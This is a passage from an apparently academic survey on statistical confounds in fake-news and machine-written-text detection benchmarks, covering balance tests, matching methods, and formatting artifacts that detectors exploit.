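The probe's output has a name in medical statistics. The propensity score is the probability that a patient receives the treatment, given the patient's measured characteristics. For documents, it is the probe's predicted probability that a document has the label "fake", given its covariates $x_1,\dots,x_r$. Leyrat, Caille and colleagues (2016), in *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials*, write the usual model, a logistic regression, as

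$$e(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_0-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\alpha_j x_j\right)}.$$

If the covariates carry no information about the label, the true score is the same for every document and the probe's AUC is 0.5.

Even when the classes are perfectly balanced, an estimated AUC will rarely be exactly 0.5. With 500 test documents in each class, its standard error is about 0.018, so values up to 0.53 are not unusual. The AUC will be higher if the researcher tests the probe on the documents it was trained on, especially when there are many covariates and few documents. Leyrat and colleagues therefore set the cut-off by simulating balanced data with the same sample size and number of covariates. They suspect imbalance only when the observed AUC exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. Their method worked well with 500 people per group, provided at least 40% of the covariates were unbalanced.

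Documents held back for testing also can't be used to train the probe. For this reason, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers classifier tests unsuitable for small datasets. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of the test. For a probe whose true accuracy is 52%, the test detects the imbalance 35% of the time with 1,000 test documents and 99% of the time with 10,000.

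### How small imbalances add up

Two classes can pass the 0.1 threshold on every covariate and still be imbalanced on a combination of them. Suppose there are 20 independent, normally distributed covariates, each with a standard deviation of one, and the fakes average 0.1 higher on each. The sum of the 20 values then averages 2 higher for the fakes. The standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{20}=4.47$, because independent variations partly cancel out, so the classes differ by $2/4.47=0.447$ standard deviations on the sum.

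In general, independent covariates with differences $d_1,\dots,d_r$ combine to a distance $\Delta$, and the best possible probe has these scores when the classes are equal in size:

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2},\qquad \mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

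| Covariates, each 0.1 apart | Combined distance | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.447 | 0.62 | 59% |
| 200 | 1.414 | 0.84 | 76% |

A detector that reads the whole text can use far more than 200 properties, so many individually negligible differences could together explain a good score. Leyrat and colleagues make the same argument about medical trials, where two slightly unbalanced risk factors can together bias a result even though neither stands out when tested separately.

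Real covariates are rarely independent. If the 20 covariates all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would largely repeat the same information, and the combined distance would be only 0.14. But correlation can also increase the distance. Suppose the fakes have slightly more words than the real articles (by 0.1 standard deviations) and slightly fewer characters (also by 0.1), and the two counts have a correlation of 0.9. Together these two covariates separate the classes by 0.447, as much as the 20 independent ones, because the fakes use shorter words. A table of SMDs wouldn't show this unless it included word length.

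### Significance is the wrong test

Many researchers check balance with a significance test, such as a t-test, and report that the classes "did not differ" if the p-value is above 0.05. With $n$ documents in each class, the t statistic is approximately $d\sqrt{n/2}$, so it depends on the amount of data as well as on the imbalance. An SMD of 0.4 with 30 documents per class gives $t=1.55$ and a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant, although the SMD is four times the usual threshold of 0.1. An SMD of 0.02 with 50,000 documents per class gives $t=3.2$, which is highly significant, although a detector using only that covariate would have an AUC of 0.506.

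Matching makes this problem worse because it usually discards documents. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents per class and an SMD of 0.2, so that $t=4.5$. If the researcher deletes 900 documents from each class at random, the SMD stays at about 0.2 but $t$ falls to around 1.4. The classes now pass the test, even though the deletions did nothing to match them. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, list such tests among the common errors in causal research.

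The 0.1 threshold is unreliable in small samples. Even if both classes come from the same population, the estimated SMD varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ documents per class. With $n = 100$, that is 0.14, so nearly half of all covariates would exceed 0.1 in absolute value by chance. Austin advises researchers to judge a difference against the range that chance would produce at that sample size. When that range is wide, the sample is too small to show much about balance.

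A balance check should establish whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, and an equivalence test does this. A conventional test starts by assuming balance, so the researcher needs evidence to reject it. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue for starting from the assumption of imbalance, so that the researcher has to provide evidence of balance.

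*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets the largest difference that would be harmless, for example 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is 0.1 or more and that it is −0.1 or less. If both can be rejected at the 5% level, the classes count as equivalent within those bounds. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

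Suppose the observed difference is 0.03. With 2,000 documents in each class, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08, and the classes pass. With 200 in each class, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.19, and the result is inconclusive. In both cases, the difference would be non-significant in a conventional test.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that the two kinds of test can also both succeed. In a large sample, a difference can be clearly real but clearly too small to matter.

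Equivalence tests need a lot of data. The number of documents required in each class is approximately

$$n=\frac{2(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta_0^2},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the bound and the $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282 for a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success. Lakens gives 1,713 documents per class for a bound of 0.1 and 429 for a bound of 0.2, if the true difference is zero.

The bound should also account for how differences add up across covariates. To keep the joint AUC of 20 independent covariates below 0.55, each difference would have to be below 0.04, and showing this would take about 10,700 documents per class. Hartman and Hidalgo's procedures test one covariate at a time, and *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to extend them to overall measures. A simpler option is to apply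 the same reasoning to the probe and require the upper end of the confidence interval for its AUC to be below some limit. If a probe has an AUC of 0.51 on 500 test documents per class, the upper end is about 0.54.

### Paired tests

When each fake article has a real counterpart, researchers can compare the two members of each pair. This removes variation that the pair has in common. Two articles on the same court ruling may both be long, and two on the same football match may both be short. The standard deviation of the differences within pairs is

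$$s_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_0^2-2\rho s_1s_0},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the members of a pair. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and both classes have a standard deviation of one, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.63. An equivalence test with bounds of 0.1 then needs about 340 pairs instead of 1,713 documents in each class.

Pairing makes the imbalance easier to measure, but a detector can exploit it just as easily because it usually sees one article at a time. Researchers should therefore express a paired result in the standard deviations of single documents. A systematic difference of 0.1 standard deviations still gives the detector an AUC of 0.53.

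Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, use a paired test for a different purpose. They prompt a language model to rewrite an article as fake news and record the probability it gives to each word of the original. To show that these probabilities tend to be higher for fake articles, they pair each real article with a fake one of similar length and calculate the difference in average negative log-probability. They then apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Unlike a t-test, it doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed.

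Here a significant result is evidence that the detector's signal exists, but it does not show whether the articles are balanced. The pairing controls only for length, so paired articles could differ in topic or tone. To check balance, Wang and colleagues would have to run the same test on covariates such as sentiment, preferably as an equivalence test.

The reported results are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe one test over all the pairs, which would give one p-value per dataset. But for GossipCop++, a dataset of machine-written celebrity news, they report 2,253 significant and 1,831 non-significant results. These must come from separate tests on individual articles or pairs, perhaps with words as the observations. If words are the observations, long articles would reach significance more easily than short ones with the same gap.

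### What a passed test leaves open

A balance test covers only the measured covariates. Babalola and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar their generated headlines and a large set of real headlines were to a small set of current headlines from a news site. The average similarity was 0.281 for the generated headlines and 0.277 for the real ones. The reported standard deviations give an SMD of 0.05, which would pass the usual threshold. They call the difference small but significant, though the same figures give a t statistic of only about 1.2.

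The generated headlines were nonetheless easy to recognise. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, names made up 0.5% of their words and 15.4% of the words in the current headlines. A program that only looked for names would tell many of the headlines apart. The embedding comparison missed this partly because it measured how similar each set was to a third set, and two sets can be equally similar to a third and still differ greatly from each other.

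The difference in names also has more than one possible cause. The generated headlines were all negative and described no real event, while the current headlines covered general news. Babalola and colleagues suspect that the model avoided naming people in negative stories. Whatever the cause, a benchmark built from these headlines would be confounded.

A probe can also be too weak to find an imbalance in the measured covariates. Suppose half the articles in each class are about politics and half have a negative tone. Among the fake articles, all the political ones are negative and all the others positive, while among the real articles it is the other way round. Each covariate is balanced on its own, and a logistic regression on the two has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe that can model their interaction labels every article correctly.

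Austin simulated a less extreme version. The treatment depended on two covariates and on their product, but the propensity model left the product out. After matching on the estimated scores, each covariate had an SMD of 0.04, while the product had an SMD of 0.45. The distribution of the estimated scores was almost identical in the two groups, so comparing those scores did not reveal the imbalance in the product.

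Lopez-Paz and Oquab explain that flexible classifiers miss fewer complex patterns but need more training data, which leaves fewer documents for the test. On a few hundred documents, a large model may do worse than logistic regression. Researchers can run both and use the higher score, after correcting for having made two attempts. They can also create an imbalance of the size they want to rule out, for instance by removing some of the negative political articles from one class, and check that the probe detects it. Even then, a stronger model may succeed where the probe failed, as GPT-5.6 did on Ovcharov's exam questions after filtering against Claude Haiku 4.5.

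## How can fabricated articles be matched to real ones?

Researchers match fabricated articles to real ones in four ways. They pair fakes with published real articles, pay people to write false versions of real stories, change a few facts in real articles, or prompt a language model to write the fakes. Each method keeps some properties the same across real and fake articles but can add a new difference for a detector to learn.

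| Method | What stays the same | What can newly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing published articles | Event, date, vocabulary | Type of article, and how false the selected fakes are |
| Commissioning fakes | Topic, length, names | Skill and habits of the writers |
| Editing real articles | Nearly every word | Traces of the edits, such as contradictions |
| Generating fakes | Whatever the prompt specifies | Human or machine authorship |

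### Pairing articles that already exist

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, paired articles from ISOT, the corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters. They needed reliable and unreliable reports on the same subject to test whether language models trust the better source when two documents disagree.

1. Draw 5,000 fake articles at random.
2. For each one, find every Reuters article published within five days of it.
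3. Convert the articles to TF-IDF weights, the rarity-weighted word counts that Verma's classifiers used, with a vocabulary of 1,000 terms.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the fake article and each Reuters article in its date window, and keep the pairs that score at least 0.7.
5. Remove duplicates.

If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the weights of term $t$ in the two articles, the cosine similarity is

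$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}.$$

The similarity score is 1 when two articles use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share no terms. If each article had ten terms of equal weight, a score of 0.7 would mean they shared seven.

The procedure produced 413 pairs, so at most about one in twelve of the sampled fakes was matched. The date window removes one of ISOT's leaks, because a fake from outside the period that the Reuters articles cover can't be matched. The similarity threshold makes the two classes much more similar in subject. The matching is still rough, because a limit of 1,000 terms normally keeps the most frequent ones, such as "senate", and drops the names of most witnesses and small towns. Two articles about different votes in the same week could therefore pass the threshold.

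Pairing does nothing about the outlet, so a detector trained on the pairs could still learn Reuters house style.

Choosing by similarity probably also keeps the most accurate of the "fake" articles and discards many of the clearest fabrications. A flagged website's article that shares most of its vocabulary with a Reuters report from the same week is probably an ordinary account of the same event, perhaps a rewritten agency story. An article about an event that never happened is much less likely to have a close counterpart. This doesn't matter for Ahdritz and Kleiman, who call the flagged websites' articles "potentially trustworthy" and need only a difference in reliability between the sources. In a detection benchmark, it would put many accurate articles in the fake class.

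The paired articles also had to contradict each other on some point. Ahdritz and Kleiman had the language model Llama 3.3 find a person who appeared in both articles, invent a harmless detail such as the colour of the person's shirt, and insert a conflicting version into each article in that article's style. Both articles in a pair therefore contain a machine-written sentence, so machine authorship doesn't distinguish them. But the model invented both versions, so the pairs can't be used to test whether a detector recognises the false one.

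Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News vs Satire*, paired articles by claim instead of vocabulary. They collected 283 fake stories about American politics from January 2016 to October 2017 and found a source that rebutted each one. They took at most five articles from any website, so the fakes come from at least 57 sites and a detector can't gain much by memorising any one site. A second researcher checked every article, and the group dropped borderline cases.

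A fake story and its rebuttal concern the same claim, but they are different types of text. A rebuttal typically repeats the false claim and argues against it, so a detector trained on the pairs could learn to recognise fact-checks. Some of the rebuttals aren't articles. To refute a story that Twitter had banned Donald Trump, for example, Golbeck and colleagues linked to his active account. The rebuttals are good evidence that the fakes are false, but they are a poor sample of real news. The researchers instead tested whether their classifier could tell the fakes from 203 satirical stories, and it was 79.1% accurate.

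When Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) collected 100 pairs of celebrity stories for *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, some of the real stories were just denials of the fake ones. In one pair, the fake headline reported that Jennifer Aniston had fought with her husband and the real one that she had not. They replaced such denials with less similar stories, in this case an article about the couple enjoying dinner, published on the day of the supposed fight. This kept the word "not" from marking the real articles, but it made the pairs less closely matched. The real stories average 709 words and the fake ones 399.

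### Matching on propensity scores

Pairing by hand becomes impractical when articles have to agree on many properties. Propensity scores reduce the properties to one number, an article's estimated probability of being fake given those properties. A researcher can pair fakes with real articles that have nearly the same score and discard the unmatched articles. In the invented benchmark of economics and politics articles, where topic is the only property to match, this would leave 100 pairs on each topic, or 200 of the original 500 fakes.

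*Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* (2020) instead uses the scores to choose words that a detector should rely on. It treats each word like a medical treatment and each article like a patient. For the word "trump", the method estimates how likely each article is to contain it, then pairs articles that contain the word with ones that don't but were about equally likely to. If the articles with the word are no more often fake than their partners, the word gets a low rank. The method repeats this for every word and gives the detector the highest-ranked words.

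The researchers tested this on the two parts of FakeNewsNet, training on the political stories and testing on the celebrity ones, and vice versa. Choosing words by matching, rather than by how many articles they occur in, raised AUC from 0.56 to 0.68 in one direction and from 0.63 to 0.67 in the other. For the political stories, the top words by frequency were "trump", "obama", "senator", "donald" and "action". With matching, they were "makes", "leaves", "confirmed", "nightmare" and "inside".

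The second list looks less tied to the politics of one period, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of matching because the baseline ranks words by frequency and ignores the labels. A fairer baseline would rank words by their association with the label, without matching. The real celebrity stories all come from one outlet, E! Online, so words typical of that outlet can rank highly. The paper acknowledges that the method corrects only for observed variables.

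The method also does not produce a single matched dataset on which other researchers could train or test a detector, because each word has its own set of pairs.

### Commissioning false versions

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues built a second dataset by paying people to write the fakes. They chose 240 real news excerpts, 40 each on sports, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education, and checked the facts against several sources. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then each wrote a false version of one excerpt. The researchers asked them to keep the topic, length and names, imitate a journalist's style, and avoid anything unrealistic. The fakes average 132 words and the originals 139.

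This design avoids several confounds. The real and fake texts cover the same topics and are nearly the same length, and the real excerpts come from many outlets. No worker wrote more than one fake, so a detector can't learn an individual's habits.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on several sets of features and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which Przybyła also used. Guessing would give 50%.

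| Features | Commissioned fakes | Celebrity stories |
|---|---|---|
| Readability measures | 78% | 50% |
| Punctuation | 71% | 70% |
| Words and word pairs | 62% | 67% |
| All features together | 74% | 73% |

On the commissioned set, words and word pairs help little, as one would expect when each fake shares its subject and names with a real article. Readability measures help most, probably because professional journalists wrote the real excerpts and crowd workers wrote all the fakes. The researchers thought that the workers imitated the reporting style well, but their printed example, a false story about the price of a games console, has obvious giveaways that have little to do with deception. It uses "it's" for "its" and ends by urging readers to "rush out and get yours today".

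The transfer results fit this explanation. A classifier trained on the commissioned set with all features had an accuracy of 51% on the celebrity stories and labelled almost all of them real. A classifier that had learned to tell journalists from crowd workers should do this, because magazine and website staff presumably wrote both the real and the fake celebrity stories. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues suggest instead that deception has different linguistic signs in the two kinds of news. The celebrity stories are also several times longer than the excerpts, which may have affected the readability measures, because these include counts of characters and syllables. Across all the feature sets they tried, classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on the other had accuracies between 51% and 61%.

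They also trained on five of the six news topics and tested on the sixth. With all features, accuracy ranged from 75% to 85%, higher than the 74% from ordinary cross-validation, even though the test topic was new. The pairing may explain this. If the researchers divided the articles at random for cross-validation, then about 80% of the time a test article's partner was in the training set with the opposite label. A classifier that used shared names and phrases would be pushed towards the wrong label. Holding out a whole topic keeps each pair together. Anyone who splits a paired dataset should keep pairs together, because otherwise the score depends partly on which pairs happen to be separated.

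The classifier that used only readability was much less stable across topics. Its accuracy was 91% on politics and 90% on technology, but 53% on business and 51% on sports, where it labelled most articles fake. How hard a text is to read depends on its subject as well as its writer, so a threshold learned on other topics can fail on a new one.

Two people who read the same commissioned set without aids scored 71% and 70%. They scored 80% and 77% on the celebrity stories, where the best classifier reached 73%.

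### Changing a few facts

Editing a real article to make it false keeps both the topic and the writer the same. Xiao and Mayer used this method to test a neural-network fake-news detector that other researchers had published in 2021. Trained on ISOT, the network had an accuracy of 0.995, and 0.987 after Xiao and Mayer deleted the Reuters tag. They then collected 100 short excerpts from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, all published in 2023. In half of each set, they changed the facts by swapping names, negating verbs and altering figures, but kept the style. The network's accuracy was 0.507 on the Reuters set and 0.492 on the *New York Times* set.

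These scores are what any detector would get if the edits made no difference to it. Suppose it labels a share $s$ of the unedited articles fake, and the same share of the edited ones. It is right about $1-s$ of the first half and $s$ of the second, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{(1-s)+s}{2}=0.5,$$

whatever the value of $s$. The fall from 0.995 therefore shows that the network couldn't find the false statements, but it doesn't show what the network had learned instead. The error rates are more helpful.

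| Source | Unedited articles labelled fake | Edited articles labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 2% | 0% |
| *New York Times* | 73.5% | 71.4% |

The network labelled nearly all Reuters articles real and most *New York Times* articles fake, almost regardless of whether they were true. This is what one would expect if it had learned Reuters house style.

Xiao and Mayer's discussion describes the opposite pattern, with true Reuters articles labelled false and false *New York Times* articles labelled true. The table above follows the notes in their code repository, CITP's *sok_misinformation*, which explain that a "positive" in the paper's error rates is an article the network labelled false. The network's results on FA-KES, a set of 426 true and 376 false stories about the war in Syria, support this reading. Xiao and Mayer reported a false-positive rate of 0.151, a false-negative rate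 of 0.843 and an accuracy of 0.521. Those error rates imply an accuracy of 0.525 if a positive is an article labelled false, and 0.481 if it is an article labelled true.

The printed results for the original, wholly unedited sets are harder to explain. Every article in them is true, so the accuracy is the share labelled real, and the accuracy and false-positive rate should add up to 1. The January 2025 preprint instead gives an accuracy of 0.727 and a false-positive rate of 0.71 for Reuters, and 0.673 and 0.705 for the *New York Times*. The *New York Times* accuracy also conflicts with the table above. If the network labelled only 26.5% of the 50 unedited *New York Times* articles real, its accuracy on all 100 originals could be at most 63%, even if it labelled the other 50 all real. At least one of the printed figures must be wrong, unless the network was different in the two tests, so the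 accuracies on the unedited sets are unreliable.

The sample is also small. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, describe 30 training runs with different random seeds and report that changing the facts without changing the style left the classifications unchanged. Repeating the training averages out its randomness but adds no articles. With 50 edited articles from each outlet, the true rate of changed labels could be as high as about 6% even if no labels changed in the sample. Counting changed labels is still a better measure than accuracy here, because it compares each edited article with its original.

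Hand edits can leave traces of their own. In one of Xiao and Mayer's examples, a report that Chinese factory activity had contracted became a report that it had expanded. The edited version still describes the news as "heaping pressure on policymakers", which makes sense only for bad news. It also gives the threshold between expansion and contraction as 30 points instead of 50, so anyone who knows the index would spot the error without checking the month's figures.

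Schuster and colleagues automated the edits. In *New York Times* articles, they deleted some occurrences of "not" and "no" at random and added the same number elsewhere, where a language model rated a negation as likely. Without this balance, a detector could identify the edited articles by counting negations. A detector trained on such articles had an accuracy of 53% when each fake contained two changes, and 65% when it contained six or ten. More edits presumably leave more traces, such as sentences that contradict each other.

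Human readers given the same task, with the negations highlighted, recognised 91% of the unedited articles but only 59% of those with two changes. The researchers found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the misclassified cases, so some of these errors were not really the readers' fault. An automatic edit doesn't reliably make a statement false, so somebody has to check the labels.

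Editing also makes the task closer to claim verification. The reporting in an edited article is genuine except for a few details, so the detector has to check whether those details are true, not whether the story was made up.

### Generating fakes with a language model

A language model can write thousands of fakes cheaply, and the prompt can specify their subject, length, tone and type of falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles and short descriptions of human-written fakes from FakeNewsNet and asked it to write an article from each, which produced 4,084 celebrity stories and 97 political ones. The datasets GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ combine these with human-written real and fake articles.

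The details in the prompt made the generated fakes much more like human ones. Su and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, a score for how closely the distributions of two collections of text agree. With the details, the score was about 72% for both datasets. When they prompted only for a fake news article with a title, it was 3.1% for the political stories and 1.2% for the celebrity ones.

Even if the prompt matches the subject and tone of the real articles, the fakes are still machine-written. If people wrote all the real articles, a detector can score perfectly by recognizing machine-written text, without learning anything about falsehood. Xiao and Mayer had ChatGPT write 250 fictional news stories in the style of Reuters. The network that had failed to detect any edited Reuters articles classified 94% of these stories correctly. It probably detected that they weren't by Reuters, since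 it hadn't been trained on ChatGPT's writing. Some of the stories were also altered accounts of real events, so the label "fake" was doubtful for them.

Schuster and colleagues avoided this confound in their experiment with Grover by using it to write both the true and the false answers to questions about CNN articles. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect in an article about Argentina's export taxes, Grover named an opponent of the president, but the right answer was the president herself. The detector had only the text to judge whether such an answer was true.

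The detector was 71% accurate on this task, compared with 83% for telling Grover's answers from human ones in the same setting. The 71% is partly an artifact of the labelling. An answer counted as fake if it contained at least one false statement, so longer answers were more likely to be labelled fake. If each statement has an independent 30% chance of being false, an answer with three statements is fake $1-0.7^3=66\%$ of the time. A classifier that used only the length of the answer reached 56%, against 51% for always choosing the more common label. The detector's accuracy was only 62% on false answers of up to ten words.

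A volunteer with the same information as the detector scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer who could look things up scored 0.84. These scores come from one person each and about 100 examples, but they suggest that when the same generator produces both classes, the text alone contains little that people or detectors can use.

Schuster and colleagues' main test has no human-written counterparts to its true and false answers, so it can't show how a detector handles a mixture of human and machine text. Testing that requires authorship and veracity to vary independently, which takes four groups of articles: human-written real, human-written fake, machine-written real and machine-written fake. If the groups are equal in size, authorship carries no information about whether an article is real or fake.

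Su and colleagues first trained their detectors on only three of these groups, leaving out machine-written real news. On GossipCop++, half of the test articles were human-written real ones, a quarter were human-written fakes and a quarter were machine-written fakes. A rule that called every machine-written article fake and every human-written one real would classify 75% of this test set correctly. Authorship gives about 0.31 bits of information about the label, slightly more than topic did in the invented benchmark.

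The RoBERTa-large model classified 85% of the test set correctly, including 99.9% of the machine-written fakes but only 78% of the human-written fakes. Su and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase real news articles, and the model labelled only 24% of these as real. On an equal mix of real and fake machine-written articles, its accuracy would be 62%, compared with 79% on human-written articles. The overall score of 85% did not reflect this weakness because the original test set had no machine-written real articles.

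Adding paraphrased real news to the training data corrected most of the bias. The results below are for GossipCop++.

| Detector | Human-written fakes, before | Human-written fakes, after | Machine-paraphrased real news, before | Machine-paraphrased real news, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 78% | 84% | 24% | 91% |
| BERT-large | 70% | 78% | 53% | 89% |
| DeBERTa-large | 68% | 77% | 38% | 94% |
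| ALBERT-large | 56% | 62% | 58% | 94% |

The detectors also got better at recognising human-written fakes, although the new training examples were all real news. This suggests that relying on machine authorship as a shortcut had kept them from learning other differences. Detectors that simply became more likely to call human-written articles fake would also score higher on human-written fakes, so comparisons like this should also report accuracy on human-written real news.

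The four groups don't remove every confound, because Su and colleagues made the two machine-written groups in different ways. ChatGPT wrote the fake news from a title and a description, making up the rest, but wrote the real news by rewording a complete article. The detectors may therefore have learned to tell expanded summaries from paraphrases, a difference that would exist even if every article were true.

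Su and colleagues checked the paraphrases. Two of the researchers rated 100 pairs from each dataset for readability, authenticity and style, and found no significant difference between the paraphrases and the originals. Yet RoBERTa, when trained without any paraphrases, labelled 81% of human-written real news as real but only 24% of the paraphrased versions. Human ratings of style are evidently a poor test of whether a detector can tell two groups apart. A probe trained to separate originals from paraphrases would have been a better test.

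A closer match would use the same prompt for both machine-written groups, giving the model the title and description of real stories as well as fake ones. But a model that has to fill in the rest of a real story will invent details, so someone would have to check every article before calling it real. Checking takes a lot of work even for single sentences. Schuster and colleagues discarded 29% of Grover's answers as nonsensical and labelled the rest by hand. On a sample of 100, two annotators agreed substantially but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

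## What do detectors of machine-written text learn from formatting?

Machine authorship is a confound for a detector of fabricated news, but it is what a detector of machine-written text should find. Benchmarks for machine-written text have other confounds, because researchers usually take the human texts from an archive or a website and get the machine texts directly from a model. Each process can introduce its own formatting, such as line breaks and doubled spaces.

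Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested how much such marks matter in English scientific writing. They audited ten sets of documents from six published benchmarks: three of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, three of peer reviews, three of abstracts from other collections, and one of research paper introductions. In all ten, models wrote the machine texts from scratch, given a title or a prompt.

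The arXiv abstracts and the peer reviews come from *M4* (2023), a benchmark covering several kinds of text, and from two detector competitions, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025. Each competition's dataset builds on the earlier data and reuses the human texts, along with any flaws in them.

### Why the human abstracts have line breaks

The human arXiv abstracts in M4 and SemEval-2024 kept the line breaks of their source files. Their median line is 76 characters, which fits the convention of breaking plain text at 80 columns. The models returned their abstracts without this wrapping, with a median line of about 480 characters. Every human abstract also contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. Writers' typing habits couldn't put a double space in every abstract, so it must come from the source files or from the dataset builders' processing.

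A program that only checks for a double space classifies about 99% of SemEval-2024's arXiv abstracts correctly. Checking for a line break works less well, because 66% of the machine-written abstracts contain at least one. The number of line breaks is more informative than their presence, since an abstract of 1,300 characters has about 16 if its lines are 76 characters long and two if they are 480.

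COLING-2025 has no such gap in double spaces, but 90.6% of its human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with only 26.3% of its machine-written ones. The pattern is reversed in IDMGSP, the set of introductions, where 24% of the machine-written texts and none of the human ones contain line breaks. Whether a line break suggests a human or a machine author therefore depends on how the dataset was assembled.

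### A probe that ignores the words

To measure how much these differences reveal, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, including document, sentence and word length, vocabulary variety, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and capital letters. Four of the features measure formatting through the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. None of the features record which words a text contains, so the model can't use topic.

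They ran the probe on the original texts and again after normalising them, replacing every line break or run of spaces with one space and every curly quotation mark or long dash with its plain keyboard version. For comparison, they trained a word-counting classifier, which ignores spacing and most punctuation. In the table, the scores for the four formatting features are AUCs and the rest are macro-F1.

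| Documents | Probe, original | Probe, normalised | Four formatting features (AUC) | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4 arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| Peer reviews (three sets) | 0.854–0.959 | 0.839–0.954 | 0.708–0.822 | 0.947–0.998 |
| IDMGSP introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
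| GPABench2 abstracts (two sets) | 0.935–0.940 | 0.934–0.938 | 0.524–0.547 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

Normalising the text lowers the probe's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on the arXiv abstracts and by at most 0.03 elsewhere. On GPABench2 and CHEAT, the four formatting features do little better than guessing. Vocabulary still separates the classes almost perfectly, and the probe can tell them apart mainly because their average word lengths differ.

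Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this difference in vocabulary, unlike the line breaks, as a legitimate signal of authorship. That is reasonable, but all the machine-written text in these collections comes from ChatGPT, and GPABench2 used four prompt templates. A detector that learns the words one model tends to use under four prompts may do much worse on another model.

They also compare the probe with the winners of the competitions, who scored 0.975 (accuracy) at SemEval-2024 and 0.831 (macro-F1) at COLING-2025. This comparison favours the probe because it was trained and tested on random parts of the same set. Both competitions tested on many generators and kinds of text that were kept out of training, as Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*.

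### Changing the format and nothing else

A benchmark can have a leak that a particular detector doesn't use. To test whether detectors rely on formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of texts and checked whether the detectors' classifications changed. They call the altered texts format counterfactuals. Each one must have the same letters and digits in the same order as its original, and a program checks this for every document.

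They first measured the formatting of the human and machine-written texts in each set, including line lengths and the frequency of double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. They then stripped the formatting from each machine-written text and made two new versions of it, $h(x)$ with the typical formatting of the human texts and $m(x)$ with that of the machine-written texts.

Let $T$ be the machine-written texts that a detector $D$ classifies correctly in their original form. The Artifact Reliance Score is the share of these that the detector calls human after the switch to human formatting:

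$$\mathrm{ARS}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}[D(h(x))=\text{human}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Some detectors change their verdicts after almost any edit, so a placebo is necessary. Replacing $h(x)$ with $m(x)$ gives $\mathrm{ARS}_{\text{placebo}}$, and the corrected score is

$$\mathrm{ARS}_{\text{net}}=\mathrm{ARS}-\mathrm{ARS}_{\text{placebo}}.$$

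If human formatting reverses 60 of 100 correct decisions and machine formatting reverses 10, the corrected score is 0.5.

This score has a weakness when a detector finds few machine-written texts. The texts it does find are probably the ones whose formatting already looked most machine-like, and these change the most when they get human formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, which uses all the machine-written texts, $M$. If $s$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1 for machine authorship, their formula simplifies to

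$$\Delta_{\text{net}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\bigl[s(m(x))-s(h(x))\bigr].$$

This is the average amount by which a text's score is lower with human formatting than with machine formatting.

### Three public detectors

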